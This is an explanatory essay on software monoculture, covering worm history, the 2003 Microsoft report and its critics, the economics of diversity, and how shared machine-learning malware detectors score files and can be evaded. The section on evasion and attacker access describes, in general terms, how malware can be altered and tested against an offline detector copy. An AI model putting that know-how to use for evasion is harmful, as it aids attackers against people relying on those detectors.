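# Software monoculture and the evasion of widely deployed machine-learning detectors

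## What software monoculture and learned malware detection are

A software monoculture is a population of computers that mostly run the same software and so share its flaws. The term comes from biology, where one disease can destroy a field planted with a single variety of a crop. Security researchers have argued since the late 1990s about how far the comparison holds for computers, most publicly after a 2003 report on the dominance of Microsoft. The same question now applies to security products, because many antivirus programs rely partly on machine learning. A vendor that ships one trained model to all its customers creates a monoculture, since malware modified to evade one copy of the model will usually evade the others.

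### What counts as the same software

In 2007 the US Air Force planned to put nearly the same operating system and applications on all its new desktop computers, and it asked a workshop of experts about the risk. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider and Birman, 2008) defines a monoculture as an environment in which most systems run "apparently identical software components for some or all services".

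"Some or all services" in the definition means that two machines can differ in nearly everything and still belong to one monoculture because they share a single component. "Apparently" allows for copies that behave alike for the user but differ internally. Windows Vista, for example, placed parts of the operating system at random positions in memory, so the layout varied between machines. This is an example of artificial diversity, which is automatic, random variation among copies of a program that leaves its normal function unchanged.

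No one sets a number at which a monoculture begins. Schneider and Lala (2009) refer to "a large fraction of the computers", and the Air Force report says that research had yet to supply a way to measure diversity. It makes more sense to ask how many machines share something and how much they share. They may share an operating system, a set of configuration choices, a trained model, or just a library (a ready-made component that many otherwise unrelated programs use). Birman and Schneider even count successful technical standards, since rival web browsers that implement the same standard inherit any weaknesses in its design.

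The share of machines that run a product matters for two reasons, which Freedom to Tinker (2004), a technology policy blog, set out early in the debate. Attackers have more to gain from attacking a common product, and an infection spreads faster through it because each attempt on a new machine is more likely to find a susceptible one. If nine in ten machines run the product, nine in ten random attempts reach a possible victim, compared with one in ten if only one machine in ten runs it.

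### Vulnerabilities, exploits, worms and patches

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a threat source could exploit or trigger. A programmer may introduce one through a coding error, an administrator through a careless setting, or a network architect by letting machines trust one another too readily. According to the engineering association IEEE, a vulnerability can cause harm only if somebody is able to exploit it and has a path to reach it.

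An exploit is an input or program that uses a flaw to make software do what its owner did not intend. For instance, a malformed email attachment might overflow the memory a program has set aside for it and cause the program to execute the attacker's instructions. Such exploits often depend on low-level details, such as where a function is in memory. An attacker who works out these details for one copy of a program can use them against every identical copy. Artificial diversity tries to prevent this by making the copies differ.

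A worm is malware (malicious software) that copies itself from machine to machine. NIST's *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops* (2013) describes worms as self-contained programs that usually run without user action. A virus inserts itself into other programs or files and often runs only when someone opens them. The worms most relevant to monoculture exploit a flaw in a network service. Each infected machine sends the exploit to others, and those with the same flaw become senders too.

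A patch is a change to software that removes a vulnerability or blocks its use. Souppaya and Scarfone (2022), in *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning*, treat patching as preventive maintenance and an ordinary cost of doing business. Uniformity helps because one patch works on every copy. But a patch protects a machine only after someone installs it, and attackers sometimes release malware before or shortly after a vulnerability becomes public.

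### How an antivirus program reaches a verdict

The older method relies on signatures. A signature is a pattern, such as a distinctive run of bytes, that identifies malware analysts have already examined. It is written by hand or extracted automatically, and the antivirus blocks any file that contains it. NIST's guide rates this approach as highly effective against known malware but much less effective against customised malware. By 2013, ready-made toolkits already let unskilled attackers produce their own variants, and a signature for one variant may not match the next.

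A learned detector classifies files, messages or behaviour as harmful or harmless using a model fitted to examples, so it can flag a program that no analyst has examined. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) describes the roughly 70 antivirus products behind VirusTotal, a service that scans submitted files with all of them, as using signatures, rules of thumb and machine learning.

In *EMBER*, Anderson and Roth (2018) published a complete learned detector for Windows program files and the data behind it. The detector is simple by commercial standards, and its design makes each step of the verdict easy to follow. Researchers still work with its successors. For example, *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) uses a classifier trained on a later EMBER release.

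The software first measures the file without running it. These measurements, called features, include the file's size, the number of functions it imports from other software, whether it has a digital signature (a certificate of origin, unrelated to malware signatures), how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs, and how many web addresses appear in its readable text. One file in the dataset is 33,334 bytes long, imports 41 functions, has no digital signature and contains 170 strings of readable text, none of them a web address. The software assigns each name, such as that of an imported function, to a slot in a fixed-length list. Every file is therefore represented by 2,351 numbers, or 2,568 in Joyce and colleagues' newer version.

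Next the model combines the features into a score. Anderson and Roth trained their model on 600,000 labelled files, half of them malicious. It consists of 100 decision trees, each a branching series of yes-or-no tests on the features. A tree has up to 31 end points, each with its own number. A file follows one path through each tree to an end point, and the model adds the 100 resulting numbers and rescales the sum to a score between 0 and 1. A suspicious value in one feature can therefore be outweighed by reassuring values in others.

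A high score means that the file resembles the malware in the training data, not necessarily that it is harmful. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) tested MalConv, a detector that learns its own features from a file's raw bytes. On a collection of 184,103 Windows files, MalConv separated malware from harmless software almost perfectly. But when Canale withheld from training all the harmless programs built with one common set of Microsoft tools, MalConv gave 18% of those programs a score above 0.999. A tree model that used measured features, as EMBER does, performed well in the same test, so the size of the error depends on the detector's design.

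In the last step, the antivirus compares the score with a threshold and treats the file as malware if the score is higher. A harmless file that scores above the threshold is a false alarm. Suppose a harmless installer scores 0.85, because it compresses its contents as a lot of malware does, and a password stealer scores 0.80. A threshold of 0.75 blocks both files, and raising it to 0.87 allows both. Any threshold that allows the installer also allows the stealer, because the scores of harmless and malicious files overlap.

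On Anderson and Roth's test files, the detector caught just over 98% of the malware at a threshold that kept false alarms below 1% of harmless files. At a stricter threshold of 0.871, it caught about 93% and kept false alarms below 0.1%. If an organisation scanned 100,000 harmless files and 1,000 malicious ones, the stricter threshold would cut false alarms from about 1,000 to about 100 but raise the number of missed malicious files from about 18 to about 70.

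That can still be a sensible trade-off, because people have to deal with the alarms. In Canale's simulation of a large company's network, simple pattern-matching rules found 73% of the attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. When Canale allowed only 100 false alarms a day, the same rules found 1%. Other designs did far better under the same limit.

Moving a detector's threshold trades missed malware against false alarms. In *Don't Trust Us* (2026), an Android detector at its original threshold was right in 93% of its alarms and missed about a third of the malware. A lower threshold cut the misses to about 16% but reduced the share of correct alarms to 85%. Better models reduce the overlap without removing it. The detector in *Bytes to Threats* (2026) missed 245 of 17,211 malicious files and flagged 253 of 13,022 harmless ones. In the imaginary organisation above, that rate would mean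 about 1,900 false alarms.

A strict threshold also makes it easier for a malware author to evade detection. A malicious file that scores 0.95 only has to be changed enough to score below 0.871, even if it still looks suspicious.

### Takeover, crash and deception

An antivirus program routinely opens files from untrusted sources. An attacker can defeat it by taking control of it, crashing it or making it classify malware as safe, and the consequences differ considerably.

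In a takeover, the attacker exploits a flaw in the security product to gain control of it. Ormandy (2016), of Google's Project Zero, found several such flaws in the antivirus engine that Symantec used across its product lines. They required no action by the user, and a worm could have spread through them. The engine ran with the highest privileges on the machine, in some cases inside the core of Windows, so an attacker who exploited it could control the whole computer. Fortune (2016) counted 17 business products and eight consumer and small-business products open to attack. Customers would have had little reason to suspect that these 25 products shared a vulnerable engine.

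In a crash, the product stops working but the attacker gains no control. A faulty update can cause a crash without an attacker, and NIST's guide mentions trouble with an update as one reason to run different antivirus products on different machines. A failed exploit can also cause a crash, and artificial diversity relies on this. According to the Air Force workshop report, an exploit that encounters an unexpected memory layout typically halts after two to four instructions. The owner then has an outage instead of a takeover, which is usually welcome on an office desktop but much less so in a military command system that has to stay up.

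In a deception, the detector runs as its programmers wrote it but returns the wrong verdict. The attacker gains no control over the detector or the computer, and the owner loses protection against only one particular file. To do harm, that file must still reach the machine, be run, and get past any other defences. But the owner gets no sign of trouble from a deceived detector, neither a crash report nor an alarm. A programmer can often trace a takeover flaw to particular lines of code and patch them, whereas a wrong verdict from a learned detector may arise from the way the whole model fits its training data.

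### Evasion and the attacker's access

Evasion means deliberately altering a harmful input so that a detector passes it while it still does harm. The attacker must therefore change the features the detector uses without changing the input's behaviour. For example, adding text to the end of a program file changes its size, byte counts and readable strings, but the program may run exactly as before.

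Detectors also miss malware that nobody disguised to evade them, and an outside observer can find it hard to tell these misses from evasions. Joyce and colleagues collected 6,315 malicious files that no product on VirusTotal flagged at first but at least five unrelated products flagged in another scan a month or more later. Some of these files were probably evasions and others were just new, but the collection does not separate them. A model that Joyce and colleagues trained themselves was also less accurate on these files. It scored ordinary malware above harmless software in 99.7% of random pairs but scored these files above harmless software in only 95.4%, so it misordered pairs about fifteen times as often.

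How an attacker finds an alteration that evades a detector depends on his access to the detector. With query access, he can submit inputs and see the detector's outputs, but not its internals. VirusTotal offers a version of this, since its report on a submitted file lists which products flagged the file and what name each gave the malware. The attacker can alter the file and try again, but each attempt leaves a copy with VirusTotal.

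An attacker can avoid that exposure by studying a copy of the detector offline, on his own machines, where the vendor cannot observe the tests. If necessary, he can buy the product to get a copy. The researchers who bypassed the Cylance antivirus in 2019 had such a copy. Offline study allows as many trials as the attacker's computers can run, and it may reveal the features, the score behind each verdict and the threshold. If customers run the same model with the same settings, the attacker's copy returns the same verdicts as theirs, so an alteration that evades his copy does not need to be tested against the victim's.

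## The argument that identical computers fail together

The problem of identical copies arose with operating systems, long before vendors shipped trained models.

### The idea before 2003

On 2 November 1988, a self-copying program later known as the Morris worm began to spread through the internet, which then linked about 60,000 computers. Eichin and Rochlis recorded in *With Microscope and Tweezers* (1989) that it broke into machines running Berkeley Unix or a system derived from it. Only a few types of machine were vulnerable.

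Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley (1997) built a general argument on that observation in *Building Diverse Computer Systems*. Manufacturers make identical copies because programs then behave the same everywhere, faults are easier to find, and repairs are easier to distribute. But a script that an attacker develops on one machine will probably work on thousands of others. If attackers had to tailor each intrusion to a particular machine, they would have to do much more work, and only sites with valuable information would be worth the effort. Those sites could then use stronger protection.

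Forrest and colleagues proposed randomly varying copies of the same program, rather than buying from different vendors. To demonstrate this, they altered a compiler (the tool that turns source code into a runnable program) to add random amounts of padding in memory, which defeated a known attack on a Linux printing program.

### The 2003 report

Seven security specialists brought the argument to a wider public, among them Daniel Geer and Bruce Schneier, who later came to doubt parts of it. Their paper, *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), applied it to Microsoft Windows. Its publisher was the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that had warned about software monopolies during the US antitrust case against Microsoft. In *monoculture on the back of the envelope*, Geer (2005) wrote that the group had invented nothing and had just put it all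 in one place, and he credited Forrest as probably the first to use the word "monoculture".

The report describes two ways an attack on computers can threaten a whole society. One is to hit a unique and indispensable system, such as an airport's flight control or the computer that handles emergency calls. The owners of such a system know how important it is and can spend heavily on guarding it. The other is a cascade, in which the attack spreads from machine to machine without anyone directing it. Geer and colleagues worried more about cascades because they spread among ordinary users' machines, which were growing in number and power while their owners' average skill fell.

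The argument begins with the flaws that identical computers share. It draws on figures from the research firm IDC, which put Windows at 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002, and from OneStat.com, which estimated its market share at more than 97%. With so few other systems in use, a worm written for Windows can spread with almost no information about its next target.

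Marcus Ranum, another security specialist, objected that no two Windows machines are alike, since they differ in settings, patches, firewall rules and antivirus software. Geer (2004), in *Is an Operating System Monoculture a Threat to Security?*, a debate with Microsoft's Scott Charney, replied that a monoculture requires only "a critical threshold of common vulnerability", not identical machines. People may notice this threshold only after they have crossed it. Geer's reply answers Ranum's objection, but it also makes the figures of 94% and 97% less informative. The risk depends on how many machines share a particular flaw, which can be far fewer than the number that run Windows.

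An infected machine then attacks others. Geer (2003), in *Monoculture*, compared this to an infected person becoming infectious. He argued that an attack spreads most easily when all platforms are exactly alike, because the attacking program has no decisions to make and only has to find new machines. The report's examples are the worms Nimda and Slammer. Nimda could enter a machine through any of five vulnerabilities, while Slammer needed only one, in Microsoft's SQL Server database and a related desktop product.

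Moore, Paxson and colleagues explained in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) why Slammer spread so fast. Earlier worms such as Code Red had to open a connection to each address and wait for a reply. Slammer fitted into a single packet of 404 bytes, so an infected machine could send copies to random addresses as fast as its bandwidth allowed, averaging about 4,000 a second early in the outbreak. Slammer infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes of its release on 25 January 2003. The traffic saturated networks and crashed equipment, leading to cancelled flights and failed cash machines.

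Geer and colleagues wrote that the two worms had attacked "millions" of Windows computers. For Slammer, this is much higher than the number of infections anyone measured. Moore and colleagues counted about 75,000 infected addresses and thought the true total was higher, perhaps considerably. Slammer sent packets to far more machines, but it infected only those running the vulnerable database software. Slammer is therefore good evidence of how fast a worm can spread through a shared flaw, but weaker evidence about the dominance of Windows itself.

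Redundancy is the usual protection against breakdowns. If a company keeps two servers and each fails independently on 1% of days, both fail together on only 0.01% of days. But if both run the same software, an attacker who can reach both can bring them down with the same flaw. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several components fail for one shared reason, so spare components do not help. Geer and colleagues concluded that protection against cascades requires more than one kind of computer or operating system.

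Geer and colleagues argued that Microsoft could not solve the problem just by fixing the flaws, because many machines stay unpatched. The patch for Slammer's vulnerability was six months old when the worm struck. Microsoft had issued 39 patches by mid-September 2003, about one every six days. Many home users did not understand them, and operators of critical systems were reluctant to install them without long testing. Geer added in the 2004 debate that nobody can patch a flaw that only an attacker knows about.

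These are good reasons not to rely on patches alone, but they do not show that diversity is the only remedy. Many network operators blocked Slammer's traffic within an hour, which was too late to prevent the infections. Moore and colleagues therefore called for defences that detect and stop a worm automatically.

The report also argues separately that Microsoft's operating systems were lower in quality than their competitors. Geer and colleagues estimated that they had four to six times as much code, assumed that complexity grows with the square of code size, and inferred that they had 15 to 35 times as many flaws. This estimate depends on the assumption, because Geer and colleagues did not count actual flaws. The argument about identical machines does not depend on the estimate, because even when a program is well written, every copy has the same few remaining flaws.

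### The demands and Geer's dismissal

The report's most specific demand was that no operating system should make up more than 50% of the installed base in a critical industry or in government. Geer and colleagues also wanted Microsoft to publish the interfaces of Windows and Office, so that other companies could replace parts of them, and to offer equivalent versions of Office on Linux and Mac OS X. They saw little value in splitting Microsoft into an operating system company and an applications company, because that would create two monopolies.

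They overstated the case when they claimed that the 50% limit would remove the monoculture risk. If two systems each ran on half the machines, one flaw could still expose half of them. Geer later cited work by Sean Gorman, who found that the danger rises sharply once a single platform reaches 43% of the machines that communicate with one another, which is below the proposed limit. A limit on operating systems also does not cover a database or library that many machines share.

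Geer was chief technology officer of @stake, a security consultancy whose customers included Microsoft. When the report was published on Wednesday 24 September 2003, he introduced himself to reporters as an @stake employee and said that the opinions were his own. On Thursday the company announced that his last day had been Tuesday. According to E-Commerce Times, @stake stated that it had not sanctioned his participation and did not share the report's views. Fisher (2003), in *@stake Axes CTO Over Security Claims*, quoted the company as denying any pressure from Microsoft. Chris Wysopal, @stake's research director, accepted that diversity is part of good defence but objected to the report's framing. He said that flaws in TCP/IP, the basic internet protocols, affect every computer on the internet, and nobody had removed it.

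Geer took up the TCP/IP comparison in the 2004 debate. He did not count a protocol as a monoculture, because it is a set of rules that many different programs can implement, but he saw a danger where nearly everyone relies on one implementation of a complicated standard. Birman and Schneider count the standards as monocultures too.

It remains unknown whether Microsoft influenced Geer's dismissal. Microsoft denied it, and Geer said in *Security Expert Geer Sounds Off on Dismissal* (Fisher, 2003) that nobody would ever be able to establish the truth. He also said that nine academics had declined to sign the report because it was "too hot for their position". Avi Rubin of Johns Hopkins University, whom Geer had approached, gave other reasons for not taking part but condemned the firing.

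The report had more effect on research than on purchasing. The US National Science Foundation gave Forrest and Mike Reiter of Carnegie Mellon University $750,000 to study software diversity, while the Department of Homeland Security went on to equip itself with more than 200,000 Microsoft desktops. Three years later, eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) still put Windows's share at 97%. By then Microsoft had announced that Windows Vista would vary its memory layout from machine to machine, and Geer claimed "total vindication". The change was closer to what Forrest and colleagues proposed in 1997 than to the 2003 demands, because Microsoft was adding variation within Windows without giving up market share.

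### How diversification changes the risk

Suppose a million machines all run one design, which has a 1% chance each year of a flaw that disables every copy. Alternatively, the owners could divide the machines evenly among ten designs, each with an independent 1% chance of such a flaw.

| In one year | One design | Ten designs |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 10,000 machines | 10,000 machines |
| Chance of losing any machines | 1% | about 9.6% |
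| Chance of losing more than 100,000 | 1% | about 0.4% |
| Chance of losing all million | 1% | 10⁻²⁰ |

The expected loss is the same because ten designs give ten times as many chances of a flaw, but each flaw disables a tenth as many machines. Diversification makes some loss more likely and total loss almost impossible. On average, the choice makes no difference to an owner who can replace machines at a steady price. It matters a great deal if the harm grows faster than the number of machines lost, which is the case Geer and colleagues had in mind. For example, a country can get by with a tenth of its hospital computers down, but not with all of them down.

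The figure of 10⁻²⁰ holds only if the designs fail independently, and separately written programs may still share flaws. If there were a 0.1% chance each year of a flaw common to all ten designs, the yearly chance of losing everything would also be about 0.1%. That is a tenth of the risk with a single design, but far higher than 10⁻²⁰.

Contagion strengthens the case for diversity. In his 2005 article, Geer considered a company in which an infection, once inside, reaches every machine. If each of *y* users has a probability *x* of letting an infection in, the probability that at least one does so, and the whole company goes down, is

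1 − (1 − *x*)^*y*

Geer set this to 50% and solved for *x*. With 5,000 users, the company has an even chance of going down if each user's risk over the whole period is about 1 in 7,200. With 100,000 users, a risk of about 1 in 144,000 is enough. Geer also calculated that if each of the 5,000 users visits one of 25 million websites at random, about 3,400 infected sites would give the same even chance.

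Suppose the company of 5,000 divides its machines equally between two systems that cannot infect each other, with the same risk per user. The chance of some infection is still 50%, but each half has about a 29% chance of going down, and the chance that both go down is about 9%. The expected loss falls from 2,500 machines to about 1,460. Unlike in the million-machine example, diversity reduces even the average loss, because an infection that enters one half cannot reach the other.

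Geer's assumption that an infection reaches every machine is a worst case, because companies can put barriers inside their networks. In the same article, Geer estimated that perhaps 15% of all desktops were under an attacker's control, based on 30,000 new infections a day, 100 days before repair and 200 million computers. Those figures give 3 million infected machines, or 1.5%, but the error does not affect the company calculation.

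### The attacker's costs and the monoculture penalty

The million-machine example gives every design the same 1% risk, as if flaws came to light by chance. Attackers who work for money choose their targets. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, express the choice in a simple formula:

value of an attack = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit

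Suppose an exploit costs $500,000 and earns $1 per victim. It makes a profit of $500,000 against a million identical machines, but loses $400,000 against one of ten designs with 100,000 machines each, so an attacker who wants money would not attack any of the ten. Diversity would then reduce the number of attacks as well as the damage from each one.

This protection would disappear if the smaller products were also much cheaper to attack. In the example, the attacker would break even once the cost fell to $100,000. Carlini and colleagues argue that costs have not fallen in proportion to the number of users. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users is probably cheaper than one for a program with 10 million, because fewer people have tested the smaller program, but it is not a thousand times cheaper. The attacker still has to learn how the program works.

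Language models can do some of the work of finding flaws in rarely used software. Carlini and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, the source code of 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. It reported possible vulnerabilities in 54 cases. The researchers confirmed 19 by hand, three of them of high severity. Running the model cost $270, or $90 for each high-severity flaw, not counting the human checking. The model could not yet produce working exploits. Carlini and colleagues considered such attacks still too expensive in practice but expected costs to keep falling. If costs do fall, software will get less protection from being rare.

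Ed Felten, writing on Freedom to Tinker in 2004, called the extra malware risk of using a popular product the "monoculture penalty". As users take this risk into account, some will prefer a less common product, which limits how dominant any one product becomes. But people also want software that works with everyone else's, which favors the popular product. A monoculture could therefore be the efficient outcome if the benefits of compatibility outweigh the added security risk.

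But Felten saw a reason the market might produce too much uniformity. Each person who adopts the popular product makes it a more attractive target and helps malware spread, which raises the penalty for all its other users. Economists call this an externality, a harm that a decision imposes on people who had no part in it. In the example above, a product with 500,000 users is at the attacker's break-even point. The next customer makes an attack profitable but bears only a small share of the risk, so he has no reason to consider the other users. They also have no practical way to pay him to choose something else. Felten hoped that researchers would find ways to keep compatibility while reducing the penalty.

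### Was rare software safe? The Witty worm

The Witty worm of March 2004 is evidence against the idea that uncommon software escapes attack. Internet Security Systems (ISS) sold firewalls, programs that filter a computer's network traffic, and several of its products shared a module with a flaw in how it read messages from the ICQ chat service. ISS and the security firm that had found the flaw announced it on 18 March, and updated versions were available. Witty began exploiting the flaw the next evening.

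Shannon and Moore (2004), in *The Spread of the Witty Worm*, estimated that the worm infected at most 12,000 machines and reached most of the vulnerable ones within about 45 minutes. Slammer had infected at least six times as many. Moore and colleagues had foreseen such rapid spread through a small population when they calculated, after Slammer, that a worm as fast as Slammer could infect a population of 20,000 machines in under an hour.

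Witty spread quickly even though vulnerable machines were rare, because it sent packets very fast. With 12,000 vulnerable machines among roughly 4.3 billion possible internet addresses, a random packet had about one chance in 360,000 of reaching one. An infected machine sent 357 packets a second on average, so it would find a victim about every 17 minutes, and each new victim began sending packets too. Witty was also running on 110 machines within ten seconds, far too many for random spread, so its author must have had a list of targets or already controlled vulnerable machines. Growing from 110 machines to 12,000 takes only about seven doublings, compared with nearly fourteen from a single machine.

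In the 2004 debate, Geer also argued that the code was too good for someone to have written it from scratch in the short time after the announcement, so somebody had probably known of the flaw earlier. If he was right, even customers who installed updates on the day of release had been exposed for some time without knowing it.

Carlini and colleagues limit their break-even formula to attackers who seek profit, so it does not explain Witty well. The worm collected no money. It overwrote random parts of its victims' hard disks until the machines crashed, and half of the infected machines were inactive within twelve hours. Having few users offers little protection against an attacker who wants to cause damage.

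Even so, the rarity of the vulnerable software limited Witty's spread. Witty took 30 minutes longer than Slammer to infect its victims. According to eWeek, Nicholas Weaver, who helped analyse Witty's code, believed it could have spread as fast as Slammer on a more common platform. The infection also stopped at about 12,000 machines because other companies' firewalls did not have the flaw. Witty therefore supports the claim that diversity limits the damage a single attack can do, but refutes the stronger claim that users of uncommon software can expect to avoid attack.

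The Witty worm's victims were unusually careful users. They were all running firewalls, and the worm entered through those firewalls. Shannon and Moore describe Witty as the first widespread internet worm to attack a security product.

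## The case for uniform software

Critics of the 2003 report mainly complained that Geer and colleagues had considered the risks of uniform software but neglected the drawbacks of using a mix of different software. Few denied that identical machines share the same flaws.

### What variety costs

Dave Aucsmith made this case in *Diversity Has a Cost* (2003), which appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy* beside an article by Geer. He pointed out that companies standardise deliberately, to spend less on buying, running and maintaining their computers. Many have also developed their own applications and would need new versions for each additional system. He added that a design defect could ground one type of aircraft, yet airlines do not fly as many types as they can.

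Scott Charney, Microsoft's chief security strategist, compared uniform software to Southwest Airlines' fleet when he debated Geer at the 2004 conference of the computing association USENIX. Southwest flew only Boeing 737s, so any of its pilots or mechanics could work on any of its planes. An order to ground the 737 would stop the whole airline, but Southwest accepted that risk in return for the savings. Charney said that companies buying from a single vendor make a similar trade-off, saving on training and making patches easier for their staff to distribute (Krazit, 2004, *Usenix*).

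Easier patching improves security as well as saving money, and Bruce Schneier, who had co-signed the 2003 report, came to give the security benefit more weight. In 2006 he told eWeek that a monoculture was less secure but attractive because it was cheaper. By 2010, when he wrote *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, he thought that one operating system locked down by experts was "far more secure" than two run by less expert administrators. The developer Mike Gunderloy had made the same argument in ADTmag's *Questioning the Monoculture Argument* (2004). He doubted that a company's staff could protect eight kinds of web server and five kinds of database as well as they could protect one of each.

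Nobody in the dispute measured the cost of running a second system. Schneier guessed that it would less than double the total, because some of the expertise overlaps. A system administrator who commented on *Software Monoculture*, the blog version of Schneier's essay, guessed that the total would at least triple, since he had never met anyone who could run both Windows and Unix competently.

Geer agreed that diversity is "neither cheap nor easy", but answered Charney that companies do not bear the whole risk of their own choices. Some will always fail to patch, and their infected machines then attack everyone else's, but the attack cannot infect a company that runs a different system. The comparison with Southwest fails here because a grounded 737 does not damage other airlines' planes.

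The cost argument is also mainly about variety inside one organisation. Other readers of Schneier's blog pointed out that a farmer can grow a single kind of potato without endangering the country, provided that other farmers grow different kinds. Likewise, each company could standardise on one system and get all the savings that Aucsmith and Charney described, while the economy still used a mix of systems. But the advantages of compatibility that Felten described tend to lead companies to choose the same product.

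### How much real machines already differ

Marcus Ranum, who had objected in 2003 that no two Windows machines are alike, was still critical in *Re: MJR on Linux/OSS* (2005), a message to a firewall mailing list. He called the whole concept of a software monoculture "ridiculous" for the time being, and added that the many versions of Linux were showing how fast administration costs rise with variety.

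Schneier accepted Ranum's objection in 2010 and made it the first of three criticisms of the argument he had once signed. His evidence was the Storm worm, which by his figures infected between 1 million and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, or at most about 1%. He gave no source for these figures. He wrote that many of the other machines had up-to-date antivirus software or were inside well-protected networks, and that defenders distributed patches and new signatures while such worms spread.

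A low infection rate across all computers is weak reassurance. Slammer infected about 75,000 machines, a far smaller share of all computers than Storm infected, but more than 90% of those that had the flaw. Differences in software and settings determined how many machines were vulnerable to Slammer, but did little to protect the vulnerable ones. Even Schneier's lower figure for Storm is about 13 times the number of infections that Moore and colleagues counted for Slammer.

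The differences on Schneier's list are also a form of diversity. Aucsmith had made a similar point by comparing computers to living things, which share much of their basic chemistry. Computers, he wrote, similarly have standard interfaces but varied defences, such as antivirus programs and firewalls. This is a reasonable defence of a uniform operating system, as long as the security products installed on it vary. It does not apply to an antivirus engine or a detection model that is itself the same on most machines.

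Gunderloy objected to comparing computers to potatoes, because farmers can do nothing for a crop once blight has struck, whereas Microsoft's programmers start work on a patch as soon as a worm like Slammer appears. Slammer was a bad example, because Microsoft had patched the flaw it exploited six months earlier. Securosis, a security research firm, made a better argument in a 2010 comment on the exchange between Schneier and Ranum. It said that attackers had been breaking into systems every week for 15 years, and that the internet kept working because companies had learned to restore their machines from backups and carry on.

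Gunderloy also doubted that popularity explained the worms. The Apache web server ran more sites than Microsoft's product, and the mail program sendmail was more widespread than anything Microsoft had made, but he knew of no comparable worms that attacked them. He blamed the poor quality of Microsoft's code and the number of people who disliked the company. But the Morris worm, which he mentioned in the same article, had spread partly through sendmail. Still, he was right that an owner cannot judge how likely an attack is from market share alone.

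### Whether two systems would be enough

Charney's most effective argument in 2004 also came from Slammer. The worm infected a tiny fraction of 1% of the machines on the internet, but its traffic slowed the whole network. According to eWeek's account of the debate, he said that if so few machines could cause this, the world would have to diversify its operating systems "not into two but into millions".

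"Millions" is an exaggeration. If 75,000 infected machines are enough to disrupt the internet, and there are 200 million computers (the figure Geer used in 2005), keeping every variety below 75,000 machines would take about 2,700 varieties. No one could maintain 2,700 operating systems either, so Charney's conclusion still holds.

But the conclusion applies only to harm that infected machines do to others, such as flooding the network. According to an attendee's published notes, a Google engineer in the audience said that Google had several platforms and that an attack from Windows machines could still swamp its Unix servers with traffic. Geer suggested limiting how much traffic each machine can send. In the engineer's example, diversity would protect the Unix servers from infection but not from flooding. They would be unreachable for a time, but their owner would keep control of them and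 their data.

Charney also argued that a half-Windows, half-Linux world would not stop a determined attacker, who could write a program that attacks both systems or launch two attacks at once. Either approach is possible, but it would require a working exploit for each system at the same time. If the owners of one system had already patched its flaw, their half of the machines would survive.

Schneier's third criticism was similar to Charney's. He pointed out that South American farmers grow hundreds of varieties of potato, whereas a company can realistically choose between two operating systems or three makers of router, and he considered two "little better than one". That is too pessimistic about total failure, which would require two separate flaws, but fairer about large failures, since a flaw in either system would still expose half the machines.

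In the debate, Geer had proposed a different way to increase variety: using some of the extra power of faster computers to give every machine its own instruction set, the set of commands its processor can execute. With this artificial diversity, every copy would look the same to users, so a company would avoid most of the training costs that Aucsmith and Charney had in mind.

Perry Metzger, another co-author of the 2003 report, told Charney from the audience that diversity would not fix everything but did help against certain problems, such as worms. Charney replied that customers should work out where diversity would help them most. By then the two sides were close to agreement, but the audience had favoured Geer from the start, and its opinion had barely changed when it voted by show of hands.

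In 2010 Schneier still accepted part of the 2003 warning. He wrote that monoculture is dangerous, that diversity is important, and that it is good to have several implementations of the same protocol. But some uniformity is unavoidable, because computers that communicate must share some standards, and he now thought that protecting the systems already in use should come before replacing some of them. He compared this to how birds raise and guard a few young, while lobsters lay thousands of eggs and leave them.

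### The Air Force workshop

The US Air Force had to decide on its plan for nearly identical desktops. On 30 October 2007, 18 speakers from industry and academia met in Virginia to discuss the security risks. They included Stephanie Forrest, who had argued for software diversity in 1997, and specialists from Microsoft, Google and the National Security Agency (NSA). Ken Birman and Fred B. Schneider (not Bruce Schneier), computer scientists at Cornell University, wrote up the findings.

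Birman and Schneider's main contribution was to divide attacks into three classes, according to who introduced the weakness. A configuration attack exploits a mistake by an administrator or a user who installs something unsafe. A technology attack exploits a programming or design error by the software's maker, as Slammer did. A trust attack exploits a network designer's assumption that a machine or program is trustworthy.

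A monoculture helps defend against attacks that exploit configuration mistakes. Setting up a computer securely is difficult, and experts can take great care over a single configuration that every machine will use. Suppose administrators set up 1,000 machines separately, with a 1% chance of a serious mistake on each. An attacker can then expect to find about ten badly configured machines and is almost certain to find at least one. If all 1,000 machines share a configuration with the same 1% chance of a mistake, he has a 99% chance of finding none. In the remaining 1% of cases he can attack every machine, so the shared configuration has to be very good.

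The monoculture does its harm in technology attacks, for the reasons Geer and colleagues gave. Any large program contains errors that no administrator can remove by choosing better settings. Birman and Schneider recommended artificial diversity as the defence, with network monitoring to stop outbreaks from spreading.

Variety can make trust attacks easier. Organisations often group their machines into enclaves, whose members trust one another more than they trust outsiders. An attacker who controls one member can use it to attack the rest. In a mixed enclave the machines have different flaws, so the attacker can break in through whichever machine is easiest to exploit. Birman and Schneider knew of no product that an organisation could add to stop such attacks. They advised the Air Force to redesign its enclaves so that membership alone gave a machine few rights over the others.

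Their immediate advice was to go ahead with the uniform desktops. They also urged the Air Force to move quickly from Windows XP to Vista, because Vista varies its memory layout, and to press the makers of other programs for similar protection. They were more cautious about running many servers on one machine, because those servers share the software that separates them, and an attacker who controls that software controls every server on the machine.

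Birman and Schneider warned, however, that deploying the monoculture without preparing for a change in attacks carried a serious risk. An attacker, even a hostile state, has little reason to use a subtle method while an obvious one works. Once the Air Force had removed the configuration mistakes, its attackers would turn to the flaws in the uniform software itself and to trust between machines. The attacks of 2007 were therefore a poor guide to later ones.

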